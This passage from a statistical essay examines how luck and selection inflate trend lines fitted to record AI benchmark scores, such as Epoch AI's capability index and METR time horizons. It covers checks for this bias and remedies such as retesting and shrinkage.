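The table has no separate row for luck because luck can affect several of the steps. A Pro model or Claude Fable 5 may have entered the list of records partly because of a lucky score, and GPT-5.1 may have missed it because of an unlucky one. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated from the published 90% intervals, which widen from 2.8 points for o1 to 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. If all of this uncertainty were independent between models and 20 contenders came out each year, the formula for steady progress would give an excess of 0.3 points at the start and 1.5 at the end, so luck would add about 0.8 points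 a year to the slope.

The true figure is probably lower, because the models share some of the uncertainty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fix the scale, so an error in the estimate for either one stretches or shrinks the whole scale. That moves all the later models together and doesn't make any of them more likely to set a record. If half of the variance is shared, luck adds a little under half a point a year. Luck would then explain between a sixth and a third of the gap, and real differences between the models would explain the rest.

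### Pauses that a records-only fit leaves out

A trend line fitted only to record scores ends at the latest record. Until a new model beats that record, the fit gains no new points, and its slope stays the same however long the pause lasts.

This happened in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's table includes 17 models released in July and August, all of which scored below both Claude Fable 5 and the trend line. Many were small or cheap models that nobody expected to lead. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were serious contenders that each scored about two points below the line, and neither affected the fit.

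GPT-5.6 Sol does enter the mainline fit. It scored 0.8 points above that line and raised the slope from 11.0 to 11.5. The model therefore looks disappointing compared with the records but slightly better than expected compared with OpenAI's earlier flagships.

By 1 September the record was 84 days old, which was not unusual, since 104 days had passed between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A longer pause would have made the problem serious. If no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 9 June 2027, a line fitted to the records would still rise 14.2 points a year and would put the frontier at 176, almost 14 points above the actual record. The slope of the carried-forward series would have gradually fallen to 10.8 points a year.

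A pause affects a records-only fit only once a new record ends it. This happened with GPT-4's long lead, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record run. In the September table, GPT-4 scored 126.19 in March 2023, and no model did better until Claude 3 Opus reached 126.51 nearly a year later. An analyst who fitted the records in January 2024 would have seen no sign of the slow year.

The slope of the earlier trend depends heavily on GPT-4. Epoch AI's line through the ten non-reasoning records rises by 6.4 points a year with GPT-4 and by 10.8 without it. There is no good reason to leave GPT-4 out, but the difference shows how uncertain the earlier rate is, and with it any claim that progress has since doubled. Dropping o1-mini from the later series changed the slope by only 0.3 points a year.

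The pause of 2026 was short. GPT-6 Astra, which was out by early October, took the lead with a score of 166, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. On 8 October, Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the index's upward trend "continues unabated".

GPT-5.6 Sol's score is about a point higher there than in the September table because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra would therefore have scored about 165 on the September scale. That is roughly midway between the values for 8 October on the records line (166.7) and the OpenAI mainline (163.1). The records line did not reflect the pause, but it was no further off than the mainline, which had included a summer release.

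The lead has changed again since then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and Hong (2026) puts Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* An analyst who wants to include them should download the whole table again instead of adding two rows to the old one, because Epoch AI has also changed the statistical method, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

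## Reading dates off the fitted line

Most people who fit a trend line want to know the date it will cross some threshold, so it helps to convert errors in the line into months. The conversion depends on how fast the line rises and, if the slope is wrong, also on how far away the threshold is.

### From points to months

Suppose the true trend rises by b points a month and will reach a threshold in T months. An analyst's line is B points too high today, and its slope is too steep by d points a month. The line then reaches the threshold too early by

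(B + dT) / (b + d) months.

If the slope is right (d = 0), the error in the date is B/b, the level bias divided by the slope, however far away the threshold is. If the line is right today (B = 0) but too steep, the error is dT/(b + d), which grows in proportion to the wait, T.

For example, let the true score be 100 today and rise by one point a month. The table shows how many months too early the crossing date comes out for three faulty lines:

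| Threshold | True wait (months) | Line 2 points too high | Line 25% too steep | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 120 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 140 | 40 | 2 | 8 | 9.6 |

The same level bias causes a larger date error when the trend is slower. If the score rose by only half a point a month, a line two points too high would reach any given score four months early instead of two.

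### Error bars on time horizons

METR's time horizons grow roughly exponentially, so it is natural to measure them in doublings. If a horizon is too long by a factor of f, the date read off the fitted line is too early by log₂ f times the doubling time. The conversions below use a doubling time of four months unless otherwise stated, so a horizon twice as long as it should be makes the date four months too early.

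In a March 2026 note on its methods, METR wrote that its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. For a single model, that is four months either way. A line fitted to a dozen models is less uncertain, because noise specific to each model partly cancels out.

The intervals are much wider for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than 14 months of progress.

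METR's suite had too few long tasks to show clearly where a strong model's fitted curve of success rate against task length passes 50%, because such a model fails few of the tasks. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and most of the human completion times for the long ones were estimated rather than measured.

METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Opus 4.6 was already within half a doubling of that limit, which is less than two months of progress. Extending a line from this suite to tasks of one working month (167 hours) means extrapolating 3.4 doublings beyond the longest horizon the suite can reliably measure.

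### Analysis choices and the newest models

The March note also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same results. Most of them lowered the horizons of recent models. Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, moved the most:

| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Equivalent shift (months) |
|---|---|---|
| METR's published method | 11 h 59 min | |
| Same curve steepness for every model | about 8 h 20 min | 2.1 |
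| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 2.6 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 3.0 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 |

The shape of the curve matters because a few failures on easy tasks can flatten it. METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. This could only improve the results, but the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the curve no longer had to fit those failures and could drop more steeply. Across all the curves METR tried, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 35%. Using one steepness for every model gave the best predictions on tasks left out of the fit.

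About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out usually changes a horizon by 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from five machine learning research tasks METR took from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these, which Opus 4.5 had never done. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. A few tasks can therefore move one model's horizon by most of a doubling while hardly affecting the others.

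The adjustment for task lengths addresses a similar bias. The longest listed times are the most likely to be too long, just as the highest scores are the most likely to be inflated. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses at a task's length are within a factor of four of the true value. To estimate how much these errors inflate the horizons, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to no noise. The result is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60% for the strongest models.

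All these choices affect recent models more than old ones, so they change the slope of the line as well as its level. If the correction grew steadily from zero to the full 35% over 18 months, it would lengthen a fitted doubling time of four months to 4.6 months. This effect pushes the forecast date in the same direction as record-value bias, but it is a separate problem because it would appear even in a fit to every model.

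At least one correction would move dates earlier, by about one and a half to two months. METR bases task lengths on successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that allowing for the failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that can't be settled from METR's public data.

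Some doublings of the time horizon also represent more progress than others. Nguyen and Fithian recomputed the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line fitted across that range can make the earlier progress look more impressive than it was.

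These differences affect how surprising a new record looks. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours and predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours after only two and a half months, and Cotra concluded that the prediction had been much too conservative. With one doubling every four months, the expected horizon was 7.7 hours. The published 12 hours is well above that, but three of the alternative estimates in the table are within about 40 minutes of the expected figure.

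### Which models METR measures

METR says readers should not treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI, although it also measures some models to answer research questions or out of curiosity. Before the November update, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon.

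METR mostly decides what to test before it knows the result, so its choice of models doesn't select for lucky scores. It does limit the number of contenders, though. From July 2025 to May 2026, METR added 13 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, several of which had little chance of taking the lead. Ten contenders a year is therefore a reasonable round figure for this chart, even though companies released many more models.

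The missing models and publication delays can both make a record appear late. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, but its horizon first appeared on the chart on 3 February 2026. An analyst who used the publication date instead of the release date would place it 11 weeks too late, which is larger than the error that luck causes in many records.

### A worked example

Suppose true horizons double every four months and ten contenders come out each year, all on the trend. Each measured horizon has independent noise with a standard deviation of half a doubling, which gives a 95% interval of about a factor of two either way. The Gumbel formula for steady progress gives an excess of 0.24 doublings, so a line through the records would cross every threshold about one month early.

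Now let the standard deviation widen to one doubling over 18 months, which is close to what the interval for Opus 4.6 implies. The excess rises to 0.89 doublings, so the line ends about 3.6 months early. Over those 18 months the true trend rises by 4.5 doublings and the record line by 5.1, which shortens the fitted doubling time from four months to about 3.5. (These figures are slightly too high, because the formula assumes that older models' scores are as noisy as the newest ones.)

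Record-value bias is largest when the noise is independent across models, because an error that all the models share doesn't help any one of them set a record. METR's intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks in the suite, and much of that error is shared by all the models. An analyst who treats the full width of the intervals as independent noise will therefore overestimate the bias.

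The next table repeats the calculation with part of the variance shared by all models. Its last column is for a fitted line that passes through 12 hours at the end of the 18 months and is extended to one working month.

| Share of variance in common | Months early at the start | Months early at the end | Fitted doubling time (months) | Months early at 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
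| Half | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Three quarters | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

The middle row follows Wang's rule of thumb for ordinary benchmarks. Time horizons could be better or worse than that. Errors in task lengths affect all models, but the RE-Bench results show that the choice of tasks can also favor a single model.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the horizons of public models were doubling about every 3.6 months. That figure largely avoids the bias in the table if the fit includes every measured frontier model, but has all of it if the fit includes only record-setters. The new suite includes longer tasks, which should narrow the error bars of the strongest models, but most of its human completion times are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Errors in these estimates are again common to all the models, so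 they add little to the effect of luck on the records.

### The first model past a threshold

Instead of using the fitted line, news reports and forecasting questions often use the date when a model first scored above some mark, such as a horizon of eight hours. That date depends on one measurement, and measurement error can put a model's score above the mark before any model's true horizon reaches it.

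Under the assumptions of the worked example, the first measured crossing comes on average one month before the first true one when the noise is half a doubling, and 3.6 months before when it is one doubling. The date also has a standard deviation of about two months in the less noisy case and four in the noisier one, so a single crossing is a poor guide to the underlying trend even after correcting for the average gap.

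Gaps between releases delay the first measured crossing. The trend may reach a threshold at any point between two releases, and with ten contenders a year the next release is on average 0.6 months away. In the less noisy case, the first measured crossing therefore comes only 0.4 months ahead of the trend. With 20 contenders a year and the same rate of progress, a lucky high score is more likely and the wait is shorter, so the crossing comes 1.5 months ahead. An analyst comparing crossing dates from a quiet year and a busy one could mistake this extra month for faster progress.

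Whether a model has reached such a milestone can depend on the analysis. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours by a wide margin under METR's published method, but it fell short on private tasks alone or after the adjustment for noisy task lengths. Someone who needs the date for a safety decision could give a range that covers these analyses instead of naming the first model to pass eight hours on the chart. Someone whose bet depends on METR's published number should use that number, even if it partly reflects luck.

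### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

*Open-weight* models are those that anyone can download and run. Analysts often state how many months these models lag behind the best closed models, and they can estimate that lag in two ways.

One way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to take the best open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. If the two scores have independent noise of half a doubling, each contributes an error of about two months, and the measured lag has a standard deviation of nearly three. A measured lag of three months would then be compatible with a true lag close to zero or close to six. If half the variance is common to all models, the standard deviation falls to about two months, which is a reason to test both models on the same tasks with the same settings.

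The other is to fit a record line to each group and measure the horizontal distance between them. This averages out much of the noise, and if both groups have equally noisy scores and equally many contenders, the luck in the two lines cancels. Unequal numbers of contenders leave a bias. The table shows how early each line is, with a doubling time of four months for both groups:

| Contenders a year | Noise of half a doubling | Noise of one doubling |
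|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 months | 1.9 months |
| 10 | 1.0 months | 3.6 months |
| 20 | 1.8 months | 5.4 months |

With 20 closed contenders a year and five open-weight ones, the estimated lag is 1.4 months too long in the less noisy case and 3.5 months too long in the noisier one. The estimate is too short if the open-weight group has more contenders, or if open-weight scores are developers' best-of-n results while an outside evaluator ran the closed models only once.

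Between July 2025 and May 2026, METR added 13 closed models to its chart but only two open-weight ones, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. METR explains that before it can test an open-weight model, it has to find a company that runs the model correctly and keeps none of the private task data.

Such sparse measurements can also inflate the lag. With one open-weight result about every five months, the latest is on average two and a half months old, while the latest closed result is less than two weeks old. Comparing the two running maximums on a random day would add about two months to the lag, even without noise. Measuring the lag only on days when a new open-weight record comes out avoids this.

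### Comparing the sizes

The errors in this table are all in months at a four-month doubling time, so they can stand side by side:

| Source of error | Change in horizon | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in records, noise of half a doubling | 1.2 times | 1.0 |
| Other curve shapes, recent models | up to 35% lower | up to 2.5 |
| Luck in records, noise of one doubling | 1.9 times | 3.6 |
| Typical error bar on one model | 2 times either way | 4 either way |
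| Systematic error in human task times | 2.3 times either way | 4.8 either way |
| Benchmark tasks instead of real work | 33 to 41 times | 20 to 21 |

The last row comes from Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. Naam estimated the METR horizons from ECI scores, which adds some uncertainty, but a gap of five doublings is too large to be measurement noise. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most real work. The 20 months could be too few, because Naam found that the horizon inside OpenAI was growing much more slowly than the charts implied.

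The choice of starting year can matter almost as much. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January 2026 version of the suite, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, or doubling times of 7.6 and 3.6 months. Extending the horizon from 12 hours to one working month would take 29 months at the older pace and 14 at the newer one. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but the November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far.

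Forecasts that depend on more than a single line differ by similar amounts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human ones. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. One method, extrapolating from the ECI, gave either July or December 2027, depending on an assumption about how much AI was speeding up research a year earlier. Less than three months before this update, the most optimistic of the group about the pace of AI had put even odds on reaching this point before 2029, and now all of them expected it in 2027.

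A one-month error from luck in the record line makes little difference compared with a spread of 16 months. It matters more when the question is about a few months, such as whether a model will pass a threshold before a rule takes effect, or whether open-weight models are three or five months behind.

The bias also matters for claims that progress has sped up slightly. Faisal describes METR's earlier chart as showing a doubling roughly every four months, compared with every 3.6 months in the new report. In the worked example with independent noise, widening error bars alone produce a slightly larger change than this. They would account for only part of the earlier speed-up, when the doubling time fell from about seven months to four. Over 18 months, that speed-up amounts to 1.9 extra doublings, while the same widening of the noise on a seven-month trend would add only about 0.9.

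## Checking a published trend for the bias

Anyone with a table of scores and release dates can check a published trend for record-value bias. The six checks below are ordered from quickest to slowest. The main example is Epoch AI's table of ECI scores from September 2026.

### Compare the steps with the error

If every record beats the previous one by many standard errors, luck cannot have determined which models set records, and the reader doesn't need to check further. If the margins are smaller, luck may have affected which models set records.

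A 90% interval is about 3.3 standard errors wide. If two models have independent errors, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The 13 ECI records of the reasoning era have 12 steps between them, with a median of 2.2 points. Only the first step, from o1-mini to o1, is more than twice its standard error. The five steps to o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are each smaller than one standard error. If half of the variance is common to all the models, four steps instead of one exceed two standard errors.

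METR's chart for 2025 has even smaller steps. In the time horizons that Epoch AI compiled, the lead passed from o3 to Grok 4, then to Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and finally Claude Opus 4.5. Each of the first four steps was less than a third of a doubling, while the standard error of each horizon was about half a doubling.

A small step does not prove that the new record was lucky, because frequent releases produce small steps even without noise. The ECI records still rose by 26 points in total, far more than any error in a single score. The check shows only whether noise could have changed the list of records. It could have on SWE-bench Verified, where more than half of the steps in 2025 were smaller than the estimated inflation.

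### Count the contenders that set no record

In the linear drift model, if a share r of contenders set records, the expected excess is −b ln r, where b is 0.78 times the standard deviation of contenders' scores around their trend. Deciding which models to count as contenders is the hard part.

The September table lists 120 releases from o1 onward, 12 of which set records. That 10% share would give an excess of 2.3b. But the formula assumes that any of the 120 could have set a record with better luck, and most were small or cheap models that had no chance of doing so.

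A fairer list has 28 models: OpenAI's mainline releases, their Pro versions and GPT-5.3 Codex; Anthropic's top model at each release; and Google's Pro models since Gemini 2.5. The same 12 records make up 43% of these contenders, so the expected excess falls to 0.85b. The 28 scores have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points around their own trend line, so b is 1.5 and the expected excess is 1.3 points. The gap between the records line and the line through all 28 is 1.7 points in the middle of the series, fairly close to the formula's result.

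Only part of those 1.3 points is luck, because the Pro models really are better. How much is luck depends on how much of the variance among the 28 scores is noise. The records' published intervals imply an average standard error of about 1.4 points. Noise would make up half of the variance if it were all independent, and a quarter if half of it were shared. Luck then accounts for 0.3 to 0.7 points of the excess, or one to three weeks of progress.

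With only 28 contenders, the share of records is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, which changes the excess by roughly a quarter. The count is even less informative about the slope. The first 14 contenders set seven records and the last 14 set five, but chance could easily explain that difference, so it isn't good evidence that the excess is rising.

### Look for scores measured again

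Measuring a model again brings new noise, so models that set records partly through luck should score lower on average the second time, while models that narrowly missed a record should not.

Epoch AI's index allows a rough version of this test because its scores change as results come in. In an earlier Epoch AI table, with data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro held the record at 153.99 and GPT-5.2 was about two points behind at 152.03. By September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had fallen 0.93 points to 153.06, and GPT-5.2 had overtaken it by rising to 153.31.

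A wider comparison can use the 73 usable models that appear in both tables and scored at least 125 in the earlier one, the range that contains all the records since GPT-4. Much weaker models are a poor comparison because the bottom of the scale moved between the tables. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, for example, gained 11 points. The 73 exclude Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, which the later table splits into separate versions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores Epoch AI holds fixed.

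| Group in the earlier table | Models | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All record holders | 11 | +0.04 |
| All other models | 62 | +0.37 |
| Record holders from o1-mini onward | 7 | −0.10 |
| Near-misses from o1-mini onward | 8 | +0.21 |

The near-misses are models that scored within two points of the record at their release. Record holders did about 0.3 points worse than the models in either comparison. Luck in the record scores would produce a difference in this direction, but the standard errors are about 0.2 and 0.4 points, so it could be chance. Most of the fall comes from Gemini 3 Pro and o3-pro, which lost 1.24 points.

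Comparing the groups' score changes with each other is safer than comparing the record holders' changes with zero, because GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150, was a record holder. If new results showed that GPT-5 had been lucky, its score would stay at 150 and the scale would stretch. A one-point fall in its underlying estimate would appear as a rise of about one point for other models near 150 and half a point for those near 140. This could hide a real fall among the other record holders.

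Changes in the benchmarks also affect the scores. Small models gained unusually large amounts, with Claude Haiku 4.5 rising 2.5 points, GPT-5 mini 1.7 and o4-mini 1.5. Luck in the old scores is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern, and the pattern makes the near-misses a better comparison than all 62 models. Epoch AI also warns in its FAQ that a model's score may shift without any new results for that model, because the index fits all the models together. GPT-5 nano scored 139.77 and 141.11 in the two tables, and 138.81 in another Epoch AI dataset that lists different settings separately.

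The test probably understates the luck in the original scores, because the later table reuses many of the old results and only the new ones dilute that luck. A clean test would rerun the record holders and the near-misses on entirely new tasks with the same settings.

### Drop points and refit

Deleting points shows how much a trend depends on particular models. Leaving out any one of the 13 ECI records gives a slope between 13.8 and 14.6 points a year, so no single model determines the rate. METR's early series was more sensitive. One reader of its 2025 chart found that dropping GPT-2 and GPT-3 shortened the doubling time from about seven months to about 130 days.

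In a public analysis of METR's records, an analyst deleted points to test whether the trend had a break. The analyst first fitted the logarithm of the time horizon with one straight line and with two connected lines, then compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The analyst then refitted both versions a few thousand times, each time removing a random 20% of the points, and two lines remained clearly the better description.

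Another commenter expected the date of the break to move by several months. In half of the refits, it fell between late February and early May 2024, with a median in late April. But in 5% of them it fell at the start of 2023 or earlier, so a few points still strongly influenced the date.

In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI ran a similar test on the 17 ECI records, drawing 2,000 samples with replacement. Two lines fit better than one in about 80% of the samples by the same criterion, and in 90% by a more lenient one.

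These results are good evidence that the break does not depend on one or two odd points, but they are not evidence against record-value bias, because every remaining point is still a record. If luck raises all the points by two units, every subset is also two units too high. If luck grows along the series, most subsets also show the false slope.

The earlier example of six equally good models shows this. Dropping each of its three records in turn and refitting the line gives slopes of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 points per release. All three slopes are positive, even though the models are not improving.

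### Read the interval

A band around a trend line can describe several kinds of uncertainty, so the reader should check what the analyst resampled. Epoch AI's September chart has a 90% prediction interval for the next record. To build it, Epoch AI recalculated the index in 500 bootstrap samples, fitted a trend line in each, added the scatter of models around each line, and took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the combined distribution. The slopes of the same 500 lines give the 90% interval for the rate of progress.

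For 1 January 2027, the line predicts 169.95 and the band runs from 166.23 to 176.37. The band does not account for luck in the original selection. Each bootstrap sample starts from the measured results, so if a model's measured score was high by luck, its resampled scores vary around that high value, and the band can be too high even if its width is right.

The same resamples can estimate the bias if the analyst selects the records again each time:

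1. Recalculate the scores of all the models from resampled results, including those that never held the record.
2. Find which models set records in this resample, and fit a line to them.
3. Repeat many times, average the lines, and subtract the line through the original records.

In the resamples, the original measured scores serve as the true scores. Any average rise above the original line therefore comes from selecting on the new noise, and it indicates how much the first selection raised that line.

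Epoch AI has used both approaches. The 2,000 samples in its earlier test of the break contained only the original records, so the test did not repeat the selection. The confidence intervals in the same analysis used newly selected records but left the scores unchanged, so no new noise could affect the selection.

For the September band, Epoch AI probably selected the records again in each sample. It writes that it computed "the frontier trend for each" sample, which suggests new selection but doesn't state it explicitly. The formula also uses a separate number of degrees of freedom for each sample, equal to the number of points minus two. This number would always be 11 if Epoch AI had used the same 13 models every time.

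The shape of the band fits this reading. On 9 June 2026, the date of the last record, the band extends 5.0 points above the line and 3.0 below, so its midpoint is 1.0 point above the line. In September 2025 the midpoint was 0.4 points above. Part of this gap comes from lopsided intervals for individual models, since a line through the midpoints of the records' own intervals ends 0.4 points above the published one. The remaining half a point or so is a plausible size for the effect of selecting again, and it agrees with the 0.3 to 0.7 points from counting contenders. The average of the 500 lines would give a better estimate, but Epoch AI published only the band.

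This estimate tends to be too low when the leaders are close, as does the ordinary bootstrap on a single leaderboard. For two equally good models, the estimated excess averages 0.23 standard deviations, but the true average is 0.56.

Epoch AI's switch to a Bayesian model does not remove the bias. Smith and Winkler's adjustment needs an informative prior, but Epoch AI currently gives every model's capability a wide, flat prior and makes no assumption about how capability depends on release date. A model that leads partly by luck therefore keeps an estimate about as high as before. The credible intervals also leave out uncertainty from some of the analyst's choices. For example, Epoch AI changes scores of exactly 100% to 99.9% before fitting, and Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, questions how much the results depend on that step.

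The new model helps with the first check because, as Barry explains, it allows direct comparisons between models. A reader no longer has to guess how much of two models' uncertainty is shared.

### Follow the next releases

If luck made a line too steep, later models should fall further and further below it. A check for this should include every contender released after the fit, even those that set no record, because counting only new records would select for luck again.

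Of the 26 flagships on the list above that came out by 9 June 2026, 20 (77%) lie below Epoch AI's line, even though Epoch AI fitted the line to that same period. Those 20 include six records and all 14 flagships that set no record. Because the line was fitted to records, the baseline for new contenders is 77% rather than half, and the check is whether the share below the line has risen above that.

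GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which came after the last record in the fit, scored about two points below the line. Stewart reports that by 23 October there were four more contenders, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 sharing the lead and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon behind them at 166. The scale had shifted upward, since Fable 5.1 had scored 164 in September. Allowing for that shift, the two leaders were close to the line or slightly below it, and the other two were lower.

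Even if all six count as below the line, this is weak evidence that the trend has failed. Six in a row has a probability of 21% with a baseline of 77%, compared with 1.6% if the baseline were one half, which would look like a clear failure of the trend.

The run ended with the next contender, Claude Fable 5.2. Stewart reports that it scored 174, above what the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. The September line gives about 168 for the model's release date, but the six-point difference is not a fair measure of how far the model beat the trend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the report on the new Bayesian method to 4 November, a few days before the model came out. A fair comparison would require recalculating the older records with the new method and fitting the line again.

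Detecting a small slope error this way takes years. Suppose the line rises half a point a year too fast, 17 flagships come out each year, and their scores vary by two points around the trend. After one year, the scores fall short of the line by an average of a quarter of a point, with a standard error of about half a point. The average shortfall would take about two and a half years to reach twice its standard error, even if the analyst knew exactly where the line should have started.

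A real slowdown would produce the same shortfall, so the reader would still have to rule one out. Like the expanding-window test, this check would not detect a constant level bias.

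## Fitting a trend that allows for the selection

An analyst who finds that luck has raised a trend line can correct the line or refit it with another method. The eight remedies below start with a simple rule for choosing models and end with a statistical model of every test result. They estimate different things, so the choice depends on the question as well as the data.

### Choose the models before seeing their scores

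The simplest remedy is to choose models by a rule that doesn't depend on their scores, such as "every main numbered model from these three companies". The analyst fits the line to every model that meets the rule, whether its score was lucky or unlucky, so the noise averages out. This requires only names, dates and scores, and the line tracks the typical flagship.

The drawback is that the line is fitted to few models. OpenAI's eight mainline releases give a slope of 11.5 ECI points a year, with a standard error of about 1.0. Luck probably adds a little under half a point a year to the slope of the ECI records, so using only one company's flagships replaces a small bias with a larger random error. Including several companies reduces that error.

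The rule should also cover future releases. Otherwise the analyst will already have seen how well a new product line scored when deciding whether it counts.

To estimate the trend in the best true score, an analyst can choose the models by their results on a different test. For example, the analyst could take the record holders on one mathematics benchmark and fit the trend to their scores on another. Luck in the choice of tasks on the first benchmark doesn't carry over to the second. But a prompt format that suits one model may help it on both. The two benchmarks also have to measure much the same ability.

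### Score the record holders again

A more direct way to estimate how good the record holders were is to test them again:

1. Use the original scores to find the record holders.
2. Test all of these models on new tasks of the same kind, with the same settings.
3. Fit the line to the new scores alone.

Luck in the original scores helped decide which models to retest, but it has no effect on the new scores. In the linear drift model, where every contender's true score lies on the trend, a line fitted to the new scores has the right level and slope on average. If contenders differ in ability, the line tracks the true scores of the apparent leaders, which are slightly below the best true scores because the apparent leader is not always the best model.

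A plain average of the old and new scores uses all the data but keeps half of the luck in the old scores.

Rerunning the models on the old tasks is cheaper than writing new ones, but it may remove little of the luck. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and their success rate depended only on the model and the task's length. Much of a model's luck therefore comes from which tasks happen to suit it, and rerunning the same tasks would not remove that part. If random variation between runs accounts for a third of the variance of a model's own noise, a rerun removes only about a third of the expected luck. On SWE-bench Verified, where most of this noise comes from the runs, it would remove more than half.

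An analyst who has results for each task can split the tasks at random instead of running new tests. The analyst identifies the record holders on one half, fits a trend line to their scores on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two lines. Splitting makes the choice of record holders less reliable, a drawback that Zrnic and Fithian point out for randomized methods in general.

All the record holders need to take the same new test, which can be difficult because companies withdraw old models. Filling the gaps with old scores is risky. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared results for seven systems that METR had measured with both versions of its task suite. One doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Mixing scores from the two versions could introduce a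 larger error into the trend line than the bias from lucky scores that retesting was meant to remove.

Developers can also reduce the noise in scores before anyone selects the best one. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 465 language models on 30 benchmarks, found that averaging a model's scores over several checkpoints (copies saved during training) made it easier to predict the performance of large models from small ones. Outside analysts rarely have access to these checkpoints.

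### Shrink the scores, then take the maximum

Without new tests, an analyst can estimate the luck in the existing scores from the noise share. This requires scores for all contenders and an estimate of the noise in each model's score.

1. Fit a line to all contenders, including those that set no record.
2. Find the variance V of the scores around this line, and the part of it, E, that comes from model-specific noise.
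3. Multiply each score's distance from the line by 1 − E/V.
4. Take the running maximum of the adjusted scores and fit the trend to it.

Among the 28 flagships on the ECI, noise makes up between a quarter and a half of the variance around the trend. The estimated score of a model three points above the line would therefore move down by 0.75 to 1.5 points.

A similar adjustment worked poorly for Xu and colleagues because it moved every score toward the average of a leaderboard full of weak entries. The adjustment here uses only contenders and moves each score toward the trend at the model's release date.

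If some scores are noisier than others, each model needs its own noise share, and adjusting for it may change which model holds the record. Suppose two models come out on the same day. One is four points above the line with a noise share of 50%, and the other is three points above with a noise share of 20%. Their adjusted leads are 2.0 and 2.4 points, so the second model is probably better.

The adjusted score is the best estimate of each model's true score, but the highest adjusted score underestimates the best true score. The adjusted scores are closer together than the true scores, so their maximum is lower. In the earlier example of 20 nearly tied models, the top measured score was on average 1.2 points above the best true score. After the adjustment, the top score would be on average 0.7 points below it.

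Multiplying the distances by √(1 − E/V) instead gives the adjusted scores the same spread as the true scores. If ability and noise are both normally distributed around the trend, the running maximum is then correct on average. This version is better for estimating the best true score, and the original version is better for estimating the ability of a particular model.

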